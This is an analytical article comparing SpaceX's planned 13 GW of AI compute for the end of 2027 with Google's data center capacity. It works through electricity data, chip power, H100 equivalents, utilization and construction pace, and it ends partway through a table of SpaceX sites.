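SpaceX plans 20 GW of power and cooling alongside 10 GW of new compute. Some of the difference is ordinary overhead, since 10 GW of computers needs 12 GW of supply at a PUE of 1.2. The remaining 8 GW is a margin, and Musk gave two reasons for it.

SpaceX starts more projects than it needs because some will run late, and it cannot know in advance which ones. The extra projects give it somewhere to put its chips if others are delayed. Leaving chips idle would also cost it far more than leaving power equipment idle. According to 金融界, by October Musk regarded power, cooling and infrastructure as a tighter limit on the industry than the supply of chips. On that view, SpaceX is also more likely to run short of power than of chips.

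The size of the margin depends on where SpaceX measures the 20 GW. If the figure is facility power, and a quarter of the new projects slip as Musk assumed in August, SpaceX would add 15 GW in 2027. It would start the year with at least the 3 to 3.6 GW needed to run its existing 2.5 to 3 GW of computers, and end it with 18 to 18.6 GW. At a PUE of 1.2, 13 GW of compute needs 15.6 GW of facility power, so the margin would be 2.4 to 3 GW.

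The 20 GW could also be the nameplate capacity of power plants. In August, Musk used "power and cooling level" and "power plant level" within a few sentences of each other, as if they meant the same thing. An owner who generates power on site and keeps a quarter extra for breakdowns and hot weather needs about 1.5 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of computers. On that basis, 13 GW of compute requires 19.5 GW of generation, so 20 GW may be only just enough, although Musk described the goal in August as "far more power" than the GPUs need. If a quarter of the new plants were delayed, SpaceX would have between 18.8 and 19.5 GW, which would leave no margin. The quarter extra is an assumption, and sites with a grid connection can manage with less.

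The margin also affects the comparison with Google. SemiAnalysis estimates a site's capacity from its buildings, generators and cooling plant, so it counts a finished hall whether or not the racks are full. Musk's 13 GW counts only installed chips. If the 20 GW is facility power and a quarter of it slips, SpaceX's sites could support 15 to 15.5 GW of computers at the end of 2027, which would be more comparable than Musk's figure to a Google total estimated from its buildings. If the 20 GW is generation, the sites could support about 12.5 to 13 GW, nearly the same as Musk's figure.

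## How large Google's total capacity is

The free part of the November SemiAnalysis article does not include a gigawatt figure for Google's capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote only that SpaceX's planned 13 GW would be "roughly equivalent" to it, which implies about 13 GW for Google at the end of 2026. Few readers would object to "roughly" if Google's total turned out to be 11 or 15 GW.

Alphabet publishes how much electricity its data centers use, which allows a rough check on their total capacity. Computers cannot draw more power than their buildings deliver, and a company has little reason to build several times the capacity it uses.

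### How SemiAnalysis arrives at a total

SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data centers and over 200 companies. It estimates each data center's critical IT power from permits, power records and satellite images, and totals the results by campus, region and company every quarter.

It then compares each company's total with the power its AI accelerators need. If the chips need more power than the buildings can deliver, either the company is short of power or one of the estimates is wrong. For Google, this check covers only part of the total, because much of the equipment behind Search, YouTube and Gmail is ordinary servers and storage.

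The method probably works best on the large campuses that Google builds for itself, where it is the only user. It is harder to apply to a rented floor in a shared building, because a satellite image does not show which tenant uses which floor. Old sites are also difficult, because Google can rewire a hall for denser racks without changing much that is visible from above.

SemiAnalysis divides a hyperscaler's capacity into what the company builds, what it leases, and what it rents from GPU clouds, which supply the chips as well as the building. "All of Google's datacenter capacity" suggests a total that includes at least what Google builds and leases.

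Part of the figure is a forecast, because the article was published two months before the end of 2026, but this probably adds little uncertainty. In response to press reports that half of the year's data centers had been canceled, SemiAnalysis wrote that its end-of-2026 forecast for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for colocation (data centers that rent space to other companies) had changed by less than 5%. Both forecasts could still be wrong, since a mistake in the method would affect every revision.

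### What "1999-2026" means

Knuhtsen and colleagues do not explain why they start in 1999, but the date fits Google's history. The company was founded in September 1998, and by early 1999 it had about 30 servers in a small locked cage at a commercial data center in Santa Clara, California, run by Exodus. For several years Google rented all its data center space. It opened its first large data center of its own in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006, and within about four years it had others in Lenoir, North Carolina; Council Bluffs, Iowa; and St. Ghislain, Belgium. All four are among the 40 locations named in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, the accounting firm's June 2026 review of Alphabet's environmental figures for 2025.

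"Capacity from 1999-2026" could mean everything Google built in those years or the total installed at the end of them. The second is much more likely, because SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have its own record of what Google built each year before 2017. Its data begin in that year, and an older description of the product offered data only from 2023. An installed total doesn't require earlier records, because a count of the buildings in use in 2017 already includes everything that survived from previous years.

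In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the firm used a similar phrase for the whole world, the "global cumulative datacenter market up through 2024", which seems to mean everything in place at the end of that year.

The two meanings give different totals when a company closes or rebuilds a site. Suppose Google opened a 20-megawatt hall in 2008 and replaced it in 2020 with a 60-megawatt hall on the same land. The installed total includes 60 megawatts for that site, while the sum of construction includes 80. If Google had closed the first hall without replacing it, the installed total would include nothing for it, and the sum would still include 20. Replacing servers changes neither total as long as the hall's power supply stays the same.

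For Google as a whole, the difference between the capacity it has built and the capacity it has installed is probably small, because most of its capacity is recent. The company used about 2.3 TWh of electricity in 2010, an average of 0.26 GW. If it had 0.5 GW of capacity then and has since abandoned or rebuilt all of it, adding up everything it has built would overstate a 13 GW installed total by 0.5 GW, or 4%. Later closures could add to this, but they would have to be very large to matter in a rough comparison.

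### From electricity to average load

According to Ernst & Young, Google's data centers used 42,415,800 megawatt-hours (42.4 TWh) of electricity in 2025. The firm reviewed this figure and found no reason to change it, but a review is less thorough than an audit, and Alphabet estimates consumption where it lacks a bill or meter reading. This is still the best available evidence of Google's size.

At 8.76 TWh a year for each gigawatt, the average load was

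42.4 TWh ÷ 8.76 = 4.84 GW.

This figure includes cooling and electrical losses. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) put Google's overhead at 9% of the energy its computers use, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, compared with an average of 1.54 in an industry survey. Dividing the total by 1.09 gives 4.44 GW for the computers.

That figure is slightly too low, because Alphabet counts rented colocation space differently. For that space, the 42.4 TWh appears to include only the electricity that Google's own machines use. Alphabet reports the landlord's cooling and lighting in a separate category of emissions, so dividing the machines' electricity by a PUE would remove overhead that was never in the total.

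The emissions figures give an idea of how much electricity this involves. Alphabet attributes 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to overhead at colocation sites. Its electricity worldwide caused about 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour before any credit for clean energy purchases, so the overhead was around 1.6 TWh. At a PUE of 1.54, the machines responsible for it would have used about 3 TWh, and at 1.3 a little over 5 TWh. Both results are rough, since the colocation sites may have dirtier or cleaner power than Google's average. They suggest that colocation accounts for something like a tenth of Google's data center electricity. If it was 4 TWh, the computers' average load was

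(42.4 − 4) ÷ 1.09 + 4 = 39.2 TWh, or about 4.5 GW.

The correction changes the answer by less than 0.1 GW.

### From 2025 to the end of 2026

An average for 2025 approximates the level in the middle of that year, eighteen months before the date in the comparison, and Google has grown quickly. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reported that data center electricity use rose by 11.8 TWh in one year. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gave the same increase as 38.4% and noted that consumption had more than doubled since 2022. Doubling in three years requires 26% annual growth, so consumption grew faster than that in 2025.

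If the computers' load kept growing at 38.4%, it would reach

4.5 GW × √1.384 = 5.3 GW at the end of 2025, and

5.3 GW × 1.384 = 7.3 GW at the end of 2026.

Nobody outside Google knows the actual growth in 2026, but there is some reason to expect it to be higher than in 2025. *Hyperscaler compute capacity set to double by 2027 as AI demand surges* (2026), a February summary of forecasts by the bank Wells Fargo, projected that the largest companies would add 22 GW in 2026, after adding 20 GW in the previous two years combined. Together with the bank's total of 98 GW for 2027, these figures imply growth of about 45% in 2026, compared with 30% a year over the previous two years. If Google's load grew by 45%, it would reach 7.7 GW by the end of the year.

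### What has to be true for 13 GW

At a load of 7.3 GW and a capacity of 13 GW, Google's computers draw 56% of the power its data centers could deliver to them. The table shows how the capacity estimate changes with the two quantities outsiders have to guess.

| Growth in load during 2026 | Load at end of 2026 | Capacity if load is 80% of it | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.6 GW | 8.3 GW | 9.4 GW | 11.0 GW | 13.2 GW |
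| 38% | 7.3 GW | 9.1 GW | 10.4 GW | 12.2 GW | 14.6 GW |
| 60% | 8.5 GW | 10.6 GW | 12.1 GW | 14.2 GW | 17.0 GW |
| 100% | 10.6 GW | 13.3 GW | 15.1 GW | 17.7 GW | 21.2 GW |

If load is 80% of capacity, Google would have had to double its consumption in 2026 to need 13 GW of capacity. At 65%, consumption would have had to grow by 60%, and at 56%, it would only have had to grow at the previous year's rate.

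Google's advertised efficiency is not evidence that 56% is too low, because PUE measures only the overhead on each unit of computing, not how full the buildings are. A company growing by more than a third each year always has newly opened halls that still lack machines. If Google's capacity runs six months ahead of its load on average, the buildings in place at the end of 2026 would suit the load of mid-2027, which is about 8.6 GW at the same growth rate. For those buildings to have a capacity of 13 GW, the computers in a filled hall would have to use an average of 66% of the power available to them.

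That seems reasonable, since servers rarely all run at full power at once and operators keep some margin. But the six months and the 66% are both assumptions. An operator that fills its halls faster or loads them more heavily could serve the same demand with 10 or 11 GW.

Whether the 13 GW is critical IT power or facility power matters less for Google than it would for most companies, because Google's overhead is low. If it were facility power, the computers' share would be about 11.9 GW at a PUE of 1.09, and the necessary load would rise from 56% to 61%.

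### Capacity that Google rents or guarantees

Alphabet's electricity figures cover the equipment it operates. When it rents computing on machines that another company owns and runs, as it does from SpaceX, the other company probably counts that electricity instead. An analyst might still attribute that capacity to Google.

Rented computing could narrow the gap if Google's own data centers run closer to full. At 70% load and with unchanged growth, they would have 10.4 GW of capacity, and Google would need to rent another 2.6 GW to reach 13 GW. That is more than ten times the roughly 0.2 GW it rents from SpaceX. Rented GPUs may make up a few tenths of a gigawatt of the total, but they are unlikely to account for most of a 2.6 GW gap.

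Leased buildings make up a larger share of Google's future capacity than of its current capacity. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, according to its quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Converting that sum into gigawatts would require knowing how long the leases run and how much of the money is for energy. Leases that begin in 2027 or later don't belong in a 2026 total, but counting capacity when Google signs for it would give a much larger number.

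Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, under which Google may have to pay the rent if a tenant fails to. SemiAnalysis tracks these guarantees by building, so it can separate the guaranteed buildings from the space Google uses. Those buildings should not count toward Google's total capacity unless Google takes them over.

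### Other figures for Google

Google published two large gigawatt figures in 2026, one of them confusingly close to 13, but neither measures how much power its data centers can take. Brandt wrote that Google had signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, and for nearly 35 GW since 2010. These figures are the rated outputs of solar farms, wind farms and other projects, many of them unfinished. A solar farm's average output is far below its rating because it produces nothing at night. Brandt compared the 12 GW to Greece's electricity consumption, about 48 TWh a year, which averages only 5.5 GW.

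In *Anthropic growth and Bedrock mix*, SemiAnalysis ranked Google first among cloud providers in secured power, ahead of Amazon. It also expected Amazon to build at least as much as any other provider in each year from 2025 to 2027. Secured power includes contracts for sites that do not exist yet, so Google could still have less power in operation than Amazon.

Wells Fargo's forecast suggests that Google's total is higher than 13 GW. The bank expects the hyperscalers to have 98 GW at the end of 2027, including 27 GW added that year, which means they would have 71 GW at the end of 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had 75 to 80% of capacity when the bank made its forecast. If they keep that share, they will have 53 to 57 GW between them at the end of 2026, an average of about 18 GW each. Google could be below that average, but if it had only 13 GW, Amazon and Microsoft would have at least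 40 GW between them.

An 18 GW total is hard to reconcile with Google's electricity use, because the computers would be drawing only about 41% of the available power at the end of 2026, assuming unchanged growth. The bank may also be counting more than SemiAnalysis does. The bank's numbers imply 49 GW for the hyperscalers alone at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 50 GW for the entire world a year earlier. The bank's forecast is weak evidence for a higher figure because its summary does not specify whether the gigawatts refer to computers or whole sites.

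S&P Global's 451 Research also keeps a database of data centers and expects Google's capacity to grow by more than 55% by 2030, but S&P Global did not publish the starting figure. If Google's electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would rise 55% in about sixteen months, so 451 Research may be counting only projects it already knows about.

Epoch AI approaches the question from the chips. Epoch AI has dated estimates for 17 Google campuses, some of them projections made in June. Adding up the latest estimate for each campus up to the end of 2026 gives about 2.65 million H100 equivalents. To convert this into power, a reader can use Epoch AI's global figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI bases its power figures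 on the rating of the chip alone and notes that a whole AI data center draws roughly twice as much. The 17 campuses would therefore need

2.65 million × 0.67 kW × 2 = about 3.5 GW

of facility power for their AI computing.

That is about a quarter of the 14.2 GW of facility power that 13 GW of critical IT power would require. Epoch AI did not intend the chart as a complete inventory. All 17 campuses are in the United States, but Google used 26% of its electricity outside North America in 2025. The chart also leaves out the ordinary servers at those campuses. Its estimates are useful as a minimum for Google's AI sites, but they are too incomplete to determine whether Google's total is 10 GW or 13 GW.

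Ownership estimates give a second minimum for Google's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google owns the most. Google's share must therefore be at least 14%. Of the 15 million H100 equivalents in the January figures, that is 2.1 million, which would need about 2.8 GW of facility power by the same conversion. Google's real share is likely to be higher.

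### How wide the uncertainty is

Based on the electricity data, Google's computers were probably drawing more than 5 GW by the end of 2025, so its total capacity a year later cannot be as low as 5 GW unless it has shrunk. A total of 25 GW is also implausible, because if electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate, Google would be using less than a third of that capacity, which would be very wasteful for a company that also rents computers from others.

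Within those limits, growth of 38 to 60% in 2026 and a load of 60 to 70% of capacity seem most likely, which would put Google's capacity between 10.4 and 14.2 GW. The implied 13 GW is plausible and falls in the upper half of this range, but the public data are also consistent with other values. Less likely loads of 50 or 80% widen the range to 9 to 17 GW.

SpaceX's planned total would be 25% larger than Google's if Google has 10.4 GW, and 8% smaller if Google has 14.2 GW. "Roughly equivalent" is a fair description of either result, though a generous one for a 25% difference.

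Google released its 2025 figures on June 30, 2026. If it keeps to the same schedule, it will publish its 2026 electricity use about six months before SpaceX's deadline. That figure will resolve most of the uncertainty about how fast the load grew. The share of capacity in use will remain a guess unless Google also publishes the size of its data centers or SemiAnalysis makes its estimate public.

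## Whether equal gigawatts mean equal computing power

Suppose that SpaceX finishes 2027 with 13 GW of critical IT power and that Google had exactly 13 GW a year earlier. The two companies could still have very different amounts of computing, because power is only one of three factors:

computing power = power reaching the chips × operations per joule × share of time in use

A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by operations per joule gives peak operations per second. Multiplying that peak by the share of time the chips are in use gives the average rate they achieve in practice.

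Critical IT power excludes cooling, so Google's unusually low cooling overhead gives it no advantage in this comparison. But some of that power never reaches an AI accelerator. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, Nvidia's GB200 systems need 1.74 times the rated power of their GPUs, so only about 57% of the power at the racks goes to the GPUs. In a hall that stores email or video, accelerators may use none of the power.

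### How many Rubin GPUs a gigawatt holds

SpaceX plans to fill most of its new halls with the Vera Rubin NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The trade site Hashrate Index puts the rack's power at about 190 kilowatts on the Max-Q setting, which favors efficiency, and 230 kilowatts on Max-P, which favors speed. That comes to 2.6 or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the processors and switches in the rack. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment elsewhere in the hall, which brings the totals to

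190 kW ÷ 72 × 1.14 = 3.0 kW per GPU on Max-Q, and

230 kW ÷ 72 × 1.14 = 3.6 kW per GPU on Max-P.

One gigawatt can therefore power about 275,000 to 332,000 Rubin GPUs, and 10 GW can power about 2.7 to 3.3 million, in 38,000 to 46,000 racks. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a different Rubin system that draws about 225 kilowatts for 64 GPUs. Excluding equipment in other racks, that is about 3.5 kilowatts per GPU, which is close to the Max-P figure.

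SpaceX could fit fewer GPUs if it buys many of the other racks that Nvidia sells alongside the NVL72. Nvidia's reference design has 40 racks, only 16 of which are NVL72s. The others hold processors, storage, network switches and a separate kind of chip for answering users quickly.

Nvidia advertises a higher density of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, or 400,000 per gigawatt, apparently counting all the facility's power, including cooling. The figure depends on MaxLPS, a set of power-saving techniques. Its software monitors how much power each rack draws and redirects the unused power to other racks, so an owner can install more racks than the site could run at full power at once. In a test on AI models answering queries, Nvidia cut the power it had to reserve for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without losing output. The advertised 40% gain for whole sites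 is still a projection, and the software is a preview version. Without that gain, the 100-megawatt site would hold about 28,600 GPUs, or 286,000 per gigawatt.

| Basis | Power per GPU | GPUs in 1 GW | GPUs in 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack on Max-P, without cooling | 3.6 kW | 275,000 | 2.7 million |
| Nvidia's site without MaxLPS, with cooling | 3.5 kW | 286,000 | 2.9 million |
| Rack on Max-Q, without cooling | 3.0 kW | 332,000 | 3.3 million |
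| Nvidia's site with MaxLPS, with cooling | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 4.0 million |

The rack figures are the better match for SpaceX's 10 GW because the company's nameplate compute excludes cooling. If SpaceX counts its chips at the Max-P power setting, it reaches 10 GW with nearly 600,000 fewer chips than at Max-Q.

The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* made a similar estimate in August, when SpaceX's target meant adding about 8.6 GW. That much power would run 2.4 to 2.9 million Rubin GPUs, so "over two million" is correct but a little low. The estimate assumes that the whole expansion uses Rubin, and SpaceX had not said how much of it would.

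The result also makes Musk's pace of 200,000 chips a month look closer to sufficient. If all of a year's chips were Rubins, they would come to between 7.2 and 8.7 GW. SpaceX would need to install 229,000 to 277,000 a month to add the full 10 GW, a much smaller increase than the older chips' power draw suggested. Reaching that pace still depends on Nvidia delivering the chips.

### From GPUs to H100 equivalents

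Counting GPUs does not measure computing power either, since a Rubin does several times the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that went into the first Colossus. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. It uses the "dense" rate, which does not rely on skipping zeros in the data. The H100 performs 1.979 quadrillion such operations a second. Nvidia lists 17.5 quadrillion for a Rubin in FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format, so

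17.5 ÷ 1.979 = 8.8 H100 equivalents per Rubin.

A gigawatt of Rubin systems therefore provides 2.4 to 2.9 million H100 equivalents, and 10 GW provides 24 to 29 million. For scale, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

How much faster a Rubin is than an H100 depends heavily on the number format. AI developers use shorter numbers where they can, because chips process them faster and the models usually lose little accuracy. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin performs 4 quadrillion operations a second, about four times as many as an H100. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, it performs 35 quadrillion. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to use 8-bit arithmetic, so the ratio rises to almost 18. Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures because most of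 the largest training runs use 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI also publishes power and computing estimates for individual sites in *AI data centers updates* and on its data center overview. These estimates let us compare how much computing different chips get from the same power. The Rubin figure in the last row comes from the calculation above.

| Site | Main chips | Critical IT power | H100 equivalents | Per GW |
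|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Wuhu | Huawei Ascend, Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 | 0.27 million |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Meta, Aiken | Nvidia B300 | 129 MW | 147,000 | 1.14 million |
| SpaceX, Colossus II | Nvidia GB200, GB300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1.18 million |
| Lake Mariner, used by Anthropic | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1.40 million |
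| Calculated | Nvidia Rubin | 1,000 MW | 2.4–2.9 million | 2.4–2.9 million |

A gigawatt of Rubin systems has about ten times the computing power of a gigawatt at Wuhu. The gap between SpaceX and Google is much smaller. Google's TPU v7 gets roughly a fifth more 8-bit computing from each watt than the chips now in Colossus II, so Google's newest data halls have the advantage today. Rubin would give SpaceX the advantage, with around twice the TPU v7's computing power per gigawatt.

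H100 equivalents work best as a measure for training. Epoch AI warns that memory, software and the speed of moving data also affect how useful a chip is, especially when it is running a finished model. Rubin's gain on that kind of work may be larger than its 8-bit speed suggests. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported that early Vera Rubin samples running the model DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200. Nvidia advertises up to ten times on a different model.

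### What Google's gigawatts run

Much of Google's capacity powers general-purpose servers and storage. They hold Google Search's index of web pages, store and deliver YouTube videos, keep email and files, and run databases and websites for cloud customers. Most of this work needs no AI accelerator, and a storage server's capacity can't be measured in H100 equivalents. Replacing those servers with Rubin racks of the same power would give Google far more AI computing, but would remove the storage that YouTube needs for its videos.

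Google's AI accelerators are mostly TPUs, which it designs itself. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. It attributed almost 4 million of these to TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google runs several TPU generations at once, and Epoch AI assumes a mix of v6e and v7 for a Google site opening in early 2026.

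The remaining million or so H100 equivalents are mainly Nvidia GPUs, which many cloud customers prefer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Google and cites an analyst's claim that a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy GPUs in large quantities. Some TPUs, such as those at Lake Mariner, run in other companies' buildings and don't use any of Google's data center capacity.

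Even the AI chips do many jobs besides running chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Google also uses them to choose advertisements, recommend content and run AI features in Search, and it rents some to other AI companies. About half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, probably uses slightly less than half of the total, counting the Gemini work that runs in the cloud.

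Google does not publish the share of its power that goes to AI, but two rough calculations can put limits on it. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. Google's quarter would need 7.5 GW, or about 5.4 GW of critical IT power without the site overhead, which typically adds 40%. This is probably too high, because it includes chips that Google had not yet installed and assumes Google's chips are only as efficient as the world average.

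As a low estimate, Google's AI chips would need 2.9 GW if 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents were running and all of them were as efficient as the TPUs at Lake Mariner. Google's electricity use suggests that it had about 7.6 to 8.8 GW of total capacity at the end of 2025, so AI's share was between a third and 70%. Half is a reasonable guess, and the share has probably grown since, because so much of the industry's new capacity is for AI.

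### The ranking by AI computing alone

At the end of 2025, Google was running 4 million H100 equivalents, about seven times the roughly 550,000 at the two Colossus sites. SpaceX's Colossus II alone now has 1.1 million, more than any other AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, while Google's largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, has 637,000. But Google has many more sites, and nothing suggests that SpaceX has caught up with Google's total.

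Repeating the SemiAnalysis comparison with AI computing instead of gigawatts requires projecting both numbers forward. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing to roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025. If Google's grew at the same rate, it would have about 12 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2026. At Lake Mariner's efficiency, these would need 8.6 GW, two-thirds of a 13 GW total. Google's older chips need more power for the same work, so 12 million is probably close to the most that Google could run within that total.

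At Colossus II's efficiency, the roughly 3 GW that SpaceX expects to have before 2027 would provide 3.5 million H100 equivalents. If the other 10 GW uses only Rubin chips, the total would be 28 to 33 million.

| Comparison | Google | SpaceX | SpaceX ÷ Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing, both at end of 2025 | 4 million | 0.55 million | 0.14 |
| All capacity, Google 2026, SpaceX 2027 | 10.4–14.2 GW | 13 GW | 0.9–1.25 |
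| AI computing, Google 2026, SpaceX 2027 | 12 million | 28–33 million | 2.3–2.8 |
| AI computing, both at end of 2027 | 24–36 million | 28–33 million | 0.8–1.4 |

(AI computing is in H100 equivalents. The SpaceX figures for 2027 are plans, and the Google figures for 2026 and 2027 are projections.)

SpaceX's plan would give it more than twice the AI computing power Google had a year earlier, because all of SpaceX's power goes to AI and most of its chips would be newer. "Roughly equivalent" therefore understates the difference in AI computing. The headline claim that SpaceX would have more "AI compute" than Google has is easier to defend than the claim about gigawatts, although nobody who made it published a calculation like this.

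Much of SpaceX's lead comes from the extra year, as the last row shows. SpaceX would finish 2027 somewhat ahead if Google's AI computing doubles that year, but somewhat behind if it triples again. New TPUs would help Google as Rubin helps SpaceX.

Companies also don't use all the chips they own to develop their own models. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million, and that SpaceX's AI division was using 615,000. Musk has in mind using a tenth of SpaceX's computing to train Grok, which would be about 3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. If DeepMind had a little under half of Google's 12 million at the end of 2026 and used half of that for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would also have nearly 3 million for that work. These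 shares are guesses, but if they are roughly right, most of SpaceX's lead would be in computing that it rents out or uses to answer customers' queries.

### How much of the time the chips work

Even a busy data center wastes much of its power. In Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other site overhead take 20 megawatts and losses at the racks take 10. Another 10 are lost when machines fail, restart or pause to save their progress, which leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. Similarly, an Nvidia executive told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the owner of a gigawatt of provisioned power is probably using only 600 megawatts. Nvidia sells products meant to reduce this waste, so it has a reason to emphasize it. Epoch AI's range for AI data centers is 60 to 80% of capacity.

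However, power draw is only a rough guide to useful work. A GPU still draws power while it waits for data from memory or another GPU, and even a well-run training job runs well below the peak speed that H100 equivalents are based on.

Google has some advantages in getting computing power from each gigawatt. It designs its chips, its data centers and much of its software together, and it has a large and varied supply of its own work, some of which can wait until machines are free. SpaceX relies more on a few large customers, who may pay for chips that they don't keep busy, although its prices give them a strong reason to use what they rent.

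If Google kept its AI chips busy 80% of the time and SpaceX only 60%, SpaceX's lead in the year-apart comparison would shrink from 2.3–2.8 times Google's AI computing to 1.8–2.1 times. Google's better utilization could therefore offset a good part of SpaceX's advantage from newer chips, but probably not all of it.

### Backup power and location

For some purposes, a gigawatt that is almost always available is worth more than one that fails a few times a year. In its guide for GB200 systems, Nvidia recommends that data centers have no single point of failure and that operators be able to service any part without shutting down the computers. This requires spare transformers, cooling units and generators, which add to a site's cost and construction time but not to its critical IT power.

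Not every large AI site follows this advice in full. Backup generators usually cover a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI, which uses them to help estimate power capacity, has found that they increasingly cover much less at the largest AI data centers. This can be sensible, because if the power fails during a training run, the developer can restart from the last saved copy and lose perhaps a few hours of work. Search and email need to keep running, so Google has good reason to pay for more backup at the sites that run them. It is hard to tell from public information how the two companies' sites compare.

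This question matters more for SpaceX because it generates power on site. A site that runs on its own turbines must handle breakdowns and sudden swings in demand as thousands of GPUs start and stop together. Vera Rubin racks contain capacitors that smooth these swings by storing 400 joules per GPU. At about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, that lasts an eighth of a second. Colossus II has batteries and a new grid connection for longer outages, and a site with both turbines and grid power can be more reliable than a site with only one of them.

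Google's computing is also more spread out than SpaceX's. The 17 Google campuses that Epoch AI tracks are in ten states, from Oregon to Ohio, and Google has others abroad. If one campus fails, Google can move some of its work elsewhere, and users far from one site are usually near another. SpaceX has around 80% of its AI computing at Colossus II, and most of the rest is at the first Colossus, in the same metropolitan area. A storm or regional power failure could stop nearly all of SpaceX's AI computing. The 2027 plan would reduce this risk, because SpaceX is looking for sites around the country.

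For training, though, it helps to have the GPUs in one place. They constantly exchange results during a run, and this is faster and simpler when they are close together. A company with a million H100 equivalents on one campus can attempt a run that would be much harder to coordinate across ten smaller campuses.

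## Whether SpaceX can build it by the end of 2027

SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computers installed at the end of September 2026, so it has to add 11.3 GW in fifteen months to reach 13 GW by the end of 2027. Each new gigawatt needs finished buildings, electricity, roughly 300,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, $50 billion. The buildings look the most achievable, because SpaceX has already put up one large hall at about the necessary speed, but electricity and money are much less certain.

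### Sites

By early November, SemiAnalysis had identified sites for more than 9 GW, of which 3.6 GW was under construction and the rest was at an earlier stage. If all 9 GW is new capacity, SpaceX would end up with about 10.7 GW and would still need sites for more than 2 GW. If the 9 GW includes computers already running at Colossus, the shortfall is closer to 4 GW. SpaceX presumably knows of some sites that outsiders have not found.

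The optimistic case depends mostly on how fast SpaceX builds. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed to the first Colossus, where SpaceX's AI division built 300 MW in 122 days, and to Colossus II, where it built 200 MW in six months. Both projects reused existing buildings. MiniHard, a newer hall at Colossus II in Memphis, is better evidence because SpaceX built it on empty land. Its walls started going up in March 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the construction time at about five months. The firm expected the hall to hold 450 to 500 MW.

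That is 90 to 100 MW a month. Adding 10 GW in 2027 requires about 830 MW a month, so SpaceX would have to build eight or nine MiniHards at the same time, all year. It would then have about

10 GW a year × 5/12 of a year = 4.2 GW

under construction at any moment. The 3.6 GW in November is not far below that. But if a typical building takes ten months instead of five, SpaceX needs 8.3 GW under construction at once, more than double what it had. The plan therefore depends on repeating MiniHard's speed at sites where SpaceX has never built a data center.

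Installing computers in a finished hall also takes time. SemiAnalysis puts Colossus II's growth at nearly 2 GW in just under a year, but SpaceX's installed computers at all its sites grew by only 0.7 GW between the first quarter of 2026 and the end of September. MiniHard alone should have had room for 450 to 500 MW by about August, yet the whole company added 0.3 GW from July to September. Some of MiniHard's chips may have arrived in October. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), Johnsen, the chief financial officer, expected the total to approach 2 GW by the end of that month. Even so, the five months cover only the construction of the building, and the computers are installed later.

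The evidence for the other sites varies a good deal:

| Site | What images, approvals or local records show | What SpaceX or SemiAnalysis expects |
|---|---|---|
| MiniHard, Memphis | Construction between March and July 2026 | 450–500 MW |
| Gun Range, Southaven | City approval on September 1 | Operating by the end of November |
| Spam, Southaven | No confirmation from local officials | Operating in December |
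| Starbase, Texas | A satellite image from October 29 | A share of more than 2 GW, with new sites at Colossus II |
| TeraFab, Texas | SpaceX's talks with county officials | Probably a data center for outside customers |

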